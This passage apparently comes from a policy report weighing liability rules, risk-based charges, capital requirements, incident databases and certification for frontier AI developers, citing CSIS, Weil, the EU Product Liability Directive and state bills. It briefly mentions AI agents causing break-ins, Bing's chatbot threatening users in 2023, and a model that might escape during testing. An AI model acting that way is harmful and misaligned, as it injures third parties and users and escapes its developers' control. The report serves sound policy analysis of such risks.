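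Incident reports allow larger changes to individual developers' charges. Officials had expected ten break-ins at each company, based on how many hours its agents ran. Inspectors confirm 20 at A, ten at B and four at C. If officials give these results a weight of one half, they raise A's charge by 50 per cent, leave B's unchanged and cut C's by 30 per cent. The table shows the first-year charge followed by the second-year charge.

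| Developer | Starting from 0.1 per cent | Starting from 0.5 per cent | Starting from 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 million, then $747 million | $2.5 billion, then $3.7 billion | $15 billion, then $20.4 billion |
| B | $1 billion, then $997 million | $5 billion, then $4.9 billion | $30 billion, then $27.1 billion |
| C | $250 million, then $174 million | $1.25 billion, then $860 million | $7.5 billion, then $4.8 billion |

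A year of reports changes how much the developers pay relative to one another. A paid twice as much as C at the start, and a year later it pays more than four times as much. But the reports hardly reduce the disagreement about how much the industry as a whole should pay, because the choice between 0.1 and 3 per cent still changes every bill 27-fold, compared with 30-fold at the start.

The adjustment for break-ins also assumes that a developer with twice as many is 50 per cent more likely to cause a catastrophe, which nobody has shown. And A might be better at detecting its own incidents, which is why the example uses incidents that inspectors confirmed. If officials counted only what the companies chose to report, C could have earned its discount by underreporting.

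The starting estimate also determines whether the charge changes anyone's behaviour. Suppose B could move from weak to ordinary safeguards for $1 billion a year. Under the central estimate, this would save B $2.5 billion in the first year, so it would make the change. With a starting estimate of 0.1 per cent, B would save only $500 million and would keep its weak safeguards.

### Correcting a charge that turns out to be wrong

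A review date limits how long an error can last. Trout would repeat the expert survey every year or so and give the programme an expiry date. Because models change quickly, officials might also need to reassess a developer whenever it trained a much more capable model. Frequent reviews make it easier to use new evidence, but they give developers more chances to lobby for lower charges.

A cap limits the damage from a charge that is too high. If the true risk is 0.1 per cent, a $30 billion bill could close developer B needlessly. But a $3 billion cap on each bill would remove B's financial reason to improve its safeguards. Under the highest estimate, better safeguards would cut its uncapped charge from $30 billion to $15 billion, but it would pay $3 billion either way. Officials could avoid this by capping the basic charge before adjusting it for safeguards. With that cap set at $2.5 billion,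 B would pay $5 billion with weak safeguards and $2.5 billion with ordinary ones. Under either cap, developers would pay too little if the pessimists were right.

Retrospective premiums adjust the bill when better information is available. Weil points to insurance for workplace injuries, where employers pay according to their expected payroll and settle the difference at the end of the year. An AI developer could do the same with the hours its agents run. If it paid $300 million in advance for 100 million hours and then ran 140 million, it would owe another $120 million. This would correct errors in officials' forecasts of activity, if they could check the developer's logs.

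Correcting an error in the risk estimate is harder. A year without a disaster is weak evidence that a charge was too high, because even a developer with a 3 per cent annual risk would have a 97 per cent chance of getting through the year safely. A government that held the charges in a fund and refunded them after each safe year would nearly always return the money, and would have very little in the fund when a disaster came. Collecting more after a disaster might also fail, because the developer could be bankrupt by then, and it would come too late to deter a developer that had been undercharged. A safer rule would refund money only when inspections or tests gave officials a specific reason to lower their estimate.

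## Should liability rules wait for the data?

A court can award damages without an estimate of how dangerous AI is, so the lack of a loss history is a weak reason to delay new rules on damages. It is a better reason to delay a charge or a capital requirement, but only if the missing data would arrive during the delay, and most of the data on catastrophes would not.

### The case for collecting data first

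CSIS recommends building an incident database first, because it is cheap and the other policies in its paper depend on the data. It warns that without loss data, a federal backstop would be "authorized in the dark", because Congress could not sensibly decide how large a loss should trigger it or how much the industry should cover first.

The database would begin without a new law, as a voluntary scheme at NIST, the federal standards agency. Congress would then require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, where companies have the most to lose by reporting voluntarily.

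Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS paper, promotes licensed private verifiers for AI. But insurers, researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, the Brussels think tank Bruegel and two leading critics of using insurance to regulate AI also support an incident database.

The warning about a backstop concerns a promise of public money, and a court that awards damages commits none. The warning also depends on reports supplying the missing knowledge. They could do this for common losses, but not for the disasters a backstop exists to cover.

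The two critics, Schwarcz and Wolff, also want reporting first because they expect insurers to choose safeguards badly while there is little evidence about which ones work. If a government increases developers' liability, developers will buy more insurance, and insurers will then decide which safeguards to demand. Insurers might instead pay for lawyers and symbolic precautions that help their customers in court without preventing accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff also think governments lost 20 years by assuming cyber insurers would collect data on attacks. They praised California for choosing reporting over liability in SB 53.

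Trout (2026) replied in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that every new risk starts without a loss history, and that AI systems are much cheaper to test than nuclear reactors were. He agrees that insurers sometimes find lawyers a better investment than safety, but he thinks it would help to make companies liable for catastrophes regardless of fault. Under negligence, a company can avoid paying by keeping evidence of carelessness out of court. It would gain much less by hiding that evidence if it had to pay either way.

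Trout's example is workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American states made employers pay for workplace injuries. Insurers' inspectors and engineers then began addressing the causes, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved over those years, so the insurers' work does not explain the whole decline. Trout wants companies to share incident data too, so he and the critics disagree only about whether liability should wait for that data.

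The expert report that California's governor requested called incident reporting a critical first step towards weighing the costs and benefits of regulation. That description does not settle how long to wait before taking the next step.

### The case for liability now

In *Liability and Insurance Comments*, a response to a draft of the California report, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued that uncertainty makes liability more attractive because damages adjust to the harm that occurs. Under strict liability, a developer can expect to pay very little if its model is safe and a lot if it is dangerous, and no official has to decide in advance which models are dangerous. Legislators who disagree about the size of the risk can therefore support the same rule. Developers also choose their own precautions, which is useful while nobody knows what good practice is.

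Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for the damage their emissions cause. Scientists have understood climate change reasonably well for decades, but that knowledge alone did not make fossil fuel companies cut emissions. Weil and Arnold think reports on AI risk would likewise change developers' behavior too little if developers did not have to pay for the harm they cause. But they reject a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure the risk beforehand, which puts them fairly close to CSIS on charges.

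The carbon comparison also depends on courts being able to trace harm to a particular AI system, which Weil and Arnold think will generally be possible. There is some reason for doubt, since outside researchers took four months to link the 2026 RubyGems attack to OpenAI.

Weil and Arnold accept that liability can produce too many lawsuits in fields such as medicine, where people often get hurt despite good care. They worry much less about too many lawsuits over catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare and it would be clear when one had happened. But catastrophes are also the harms most likely to bankrupt a developer before it has paid damages.

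Lawsuits can produce data as well as compensation. A court can order a developer to hand over logs and internal messages, which the American reporting laws do not require. Anaesthetists learned a great deal from old malpractice files. But companies know that courts can do this. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible fault could later help a plaintiff.

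Casper and colleagues would require developers to document their risks and precautions, and would let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined gave courts that power. Their proposal is an argument for introducing reporting and liability together, because mandatory records limit what a company can hide from a court, and the prospect of damages gives victims' lawyers a reason to check the records.

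Delay also has a direct cost for victims. Suppose that AI systems injure 1,000 people a year, that each person loses $100,000, and that 20 per cent of them can recover their losses under existing law but 60 per cent could under a clearer rule. A two-year delay would leave 800 more people uncompensated, with total losses of $80 million. A legislature could not easily compensate them later, because new liability rules usually apply only to later events.

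Casper and colleagues object more generally to making policy wait for proof. The available evidence is skewed toward harms that are easy to measure or have already happened, and companies choose much of what the public sees. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Casper and colleagues compare recent calls for more evidence about AI with those that helped tobacco and fossil fuel companies delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but an argument for delay can be correct even if the people making it benefit.

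Their paper supports early liability less than it may appear to. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing limits on what developers may do with AI, but they think it makes record-keeping and reporting rules, including incident and compute reports, more urgent. New liability rules do not clearly belong to either group, because they do not forbid anything but could cost a developer far more than paperwork would.

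### Would insurers adapt without help?

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about whether insurers can cover AI liability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies cover some of it, and Abraham and Sharkey expect specialised cover to grow as cyber insurance did, which became a $16.6 billion business in the United States. If they are right, a government can expand liability now without leaving companies unable to buy insurance. They also want courts to treat each kind of liability separately, so that a rule about who pays for injuries need not apply to other losses.

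CSIS accepts that recent growth in AI insurance partly supports this view, but argues that better data could bring a mature market years sooner. It adds that if the optimists are right, a government backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. That claim is too hopeful, because developers who expect the government to cover the worst losses may take more risks long before it has to. A thriving insurance market also would not necessarily reduce harm, since cyber insurers made money without making their customers much more secure.

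### A strict liability bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would impose strict liability without waiting for any data. The institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI and other technologies. Its bill would cover general-purpose models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, and would apply only after a catastrophe with at least one of these results:

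- 100 or more deaths
- 500 or more serious injuries
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- $1 billion or more of property damage

Harm can count towards these totals over any 12 months, so 100,000 cases of property damage costing $10,000 each would qualify.

Under the bill, victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the developer's systems. If several frontier developers helped build the model, victims could claim the full amount from any of them. A company that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would also cancel contracts that force customers to cover a frontier developer's liability.

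No official would have to estimate a probability, so the law could take effect immediately. But its compute threshold would exclude most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The institute also mentions no compulsory insurance or capital requirement in its summary, so the judgment-proof problem would remain. The law would work best for disasters that cost more than $1 billion but less than the developer is worth.

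Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to broad strict liability because it would make customers pay for insurance that duplicates the health insurance many victims already have. If an injury costs $50,000 and the victim's health insurer covers $40,000 of it, a developer's liability insurance for the full $50,000 duplicates that $40,000 of cover. Developers pass their premiums on in higher prices, so customers pay for both policies. Strict liability may make products safer, but customers are still worse off if the extra safety is worth less to them than the extra insurance costs.

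Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that victims' own insurance is a reason for strict liability. Health insurers do not charge people more for using a risky AI product, so customers have little reason to look for a safer one. Logue would make companies pay for all physical injuries from their AI systems, through a scheme like workers' compensation that would replace lawsuits over those injuries. He would not extend this to financial advice, because a market crash hurts everyone at once and an adviser cannot prevent it.

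Both arguments fit everyday injuries better than catastrophes. Geistfeld's objection is somewhat weaker for catastrophes because many of the victims would never have bought the product, so they would not pay its higher price. Logue's case is also weaker because it depends on injuries being independent enough to insure.

### What a two-year delay could cost

The case for delaying a charge until the data arrive depends on whether a wrong charge would do more damage in the meantime than no charge. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion might cause a $500 billion disaster, and spending an extra $1 billion a year on security would halve the risk. Officials think the annual risk is either 0.1 per cent or 3 per cent. They give the higher figure a probability of about 14 per cent, which makes the average 0.5 per cent.

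Without a charge, the developer does not buy the security, because even at the higher risk it would save only $750 million of its own money. A charge set at the average would be $2.5 billion a year without the security and $1.25 billion with it, so the developer would buy. Whether society gains depends on the true risk:

- At 3 per cent, the security prevents $7.5 billion of expected harm a year, for a net gain of $6.5 billion.
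- At 0.1 per cent, it prevents only $250 million, for a net loss of $750 million.

The government receives the $1.25 billion that the developer still pays, so that money is not a loss to society. Weighting the two results by their probabilities gives an average net gain of $250 million a year, so a two-year delay would cost $500 million per developer. The charge is worth having whenever the average estimate of the risk is above 0.4 per cent, where halving the risk saves as much as the security costs.

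Waiting might still be worthwhile if it led to a better decision afterwards. The table compares the average net gain over ten years when the government charges from the start with the gain when it waits two years first.

| Assumption | Charge now | Wait two years |
|---|---|---|
| Reports reveal the true risk after two years, and the government can then drop or change the charge | $7.7 billion | $7.2 billion |
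| Reports reveal the true risk after two years, but the government cannot change a charge it has already imposed | $2.5 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Reports reveal nothing about the risk | $2.5 billion | $2.0 billion |

A government that can revise the charge later gains nothing by waiting to impose it, because it receives the same reports either way. Waiting is better if an early charge would be permanent, or if it would lead developers to hide the incidents that would have revealed the risk.

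Lost projects can also reverse the answer. Suppose the charge made the developer abandon work that would be worth $400 million a year to the public if the risk is low, and nothing on balance if it is high. Charging now would lose about $95 million a year on average. If the charge did not depend on the developer's security, charging early would raise money but would not make anyone safer.

The third row of the table is the most realistic for catastrophes. If five developers each went two years without a disaster, the average estimate would fall only from 0.5 to 0.41 per cent, and the charge would still be barely worth having. After a few more months without a disaster, it would be better not to have the charge, but only slightly. The first row is more realistic for common harms, because a year or two of good reports could establish how often they occur.

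### Damages, charges and capital requirements

Damages benefit least from waiting for the data. If the true risk turned out to be 0.1 per cent instead of 3 per cent, a developer's expected payments would fall without any change in the law. A court's mistake usually affects one case, and a higher court can correct it. Strict liability could give a developer a reason to take care from the first day if the possible accident is one it can afford, such as one costing $5 billion. The case for acting now is strongest for harm to people who have no contract with the developer. It is weaker for customers' everyday losses, because contracts can settle who pays for many of them and Geistfeld's objection applies.

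An early charge makes sense if the government can measure safeguards, revise the amount and keep developers reporting honestly. A government that cannot yet do these things has good reason to wait, but it needs inspectors more than loss data.

The case for delay is strongest for large capital requirements. If reserves cost 8 per cent a year more than they earn, an extra $10 billion in reserves would cost a developer $800 million a year. At a 0.5 per cent annual risk of a $500 billion disaster, that extra reserve would pay victims an average of only $50 million a year, and even at 3 per cent only $300 million.

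Capital requirements look more worthwhile for smaller, more frequent accidents. Suppose a start-up with $100 million has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a $500 million loss. Holding another $400 million of capital would cost it $32 million a year and provide victims with an average of $40 million a year. But a regulator needs fairly good data to distinguish this company from a much safer one, and a mistake could drive a useful competitor out of business. A low fixed minimum, like the $5 million of cover that California required for driverless cars, avoids most of this problem.

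### Did reporting lead to liability?

California has so far adopted reporting requirements instead of new liability rules. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the liability bill that preceded SB 53, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science", as Casper and colleagues note.

California has yet to publish its first summary of the reports, so they may still lead to liability rules. But SB 53 doesn't require legislators to reconsider such rules by a set date or after a set amount of data has been collected. Existing liability law remains in use alongside SB 53, as the attorney general's suit against OpenAI shows.

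The European Union originally planned both reporting and liability rules. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts presume what caused a victim's harm unless the company disproved it, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

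In February 2025, the Commission said it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American criticism may have influenced the decision, but says the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May, a parliamentary committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

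Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, calls the result an inversion because the EU began with liability reform and ended up relying mainly on rules that companies must follow in advance. The EU kept the AI Act and its reporting duties but dropped the liability law written for AI. The Commission blamed political disagreement rather than a shortage of data.

The EU has extended an older form of strict liability to AI. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026.

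The victim must still prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, which gives it a reason to keep good records even without a reporting law.

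The directive does not cover much of the harm that AI agents caused in 2026. Only individuals can claim, so companies such as Hugging Face could not. Individuals cannot claim for financial loss alone, or for property they use only for work. A manufacturer is also not liable if it had not yet put the product on the market or into service, and this exemption might apply to a model that escaped during testing.

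Another defence applies if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This could greatly help AI developers, because they often cannot explain why a model fails. Published incident reports would weaken the defence, since a developer could hardly call a defect undiscoverable after a competitor had reported it.

CSIS doubts that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will achieve much. The 1985 version produced few successful claims, and the law professor Andrea Bertolini thinks the new version keeps the limits that made the old one ineffective. Many national parliaments were also slow to adopt the revision. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported that by June 2026 about a third of member states had published draft laws and only Hungary had passed one. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December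 that Ireland had not yet published a draft, although its government still expected to meet the deadline.

The old rules still cover products already on the market. Jones Day thinks a substantial modification or update could bring such a product under the new rules, and developers replace and update their models so often that the new rules could cover many of them fairly soon.

Britain may follow. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, proposed extending strict product liability to software and AI. It expects to finish its report in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). The Commission would keep the existing defences, update them for digital products, and allow up to 25 years for claims over hidden injuries, according to its *Product liability* page.

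### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Some legislators would use liability to bargain with AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls ordinary liability a stick and immunity a carrot that a government can offer to companies that accept audits and disclose information. Under such a law, oversight would partly replace companies' duty to pay for harm.

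California's SB 813 would have protected developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. Fathom backed the bill, which failed in 2026, according to Weil. Connecticut passed a milder version in June. From July 2027, the state can license up to five private verifiers in a voluntary pilot. Their certification will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. The University of Connecticut will recommend whether to make the scheme permanent.

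An Ohio bill that was still in committee in August would give companies stronger protection. For risks that a verifier had checked, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hidden a serious risk it discovered later.

How strongly certification protects a company from liability affects how much care the company takes. Suppose a precaution that is not on the verifier's list costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of expected harm. A developer that expects to pay for 80 per cent of the harm it causes would save $24 million, so it would buy the precaution. With complete immunity, it would save nothing and would not buy it. If certification only reduced the developer's expected share to 50 per cent, it would save $15 million and still buy the precaution.

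Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. Banks chose and paid credit-rating agencies in the same way before the 2008 financial crisis, which gave the agencies a reason to be lenient. He contrasts this with Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products and built its reputation while fire insurers paid for its work. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, but their customers want strict tests because they are usually the people at risk. Many victims of a frontier AI accident would not be the developer's customers and would have no such influence.

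CSIS replies that states would license the verifiers, and that the Connecticut and Ohio laws would bar verifiers' staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them. Ohio would also cancel the protection if a company misled its verifier. These rules address fraud and obvious conflicts of interest better than they address a verifier's ordinary wish to keep a client.

Weil and Arnold add that granting immunity in return for duties as light as disclosure and outside checks would be historically unusual. Immunity would also leave fewer lawsuits to learn from. A state could avoid that loss by giving companies only a limited advantage in court, as Connecticut does, and requiring them to report their incidents, including the final cost of each, to qualify for it.
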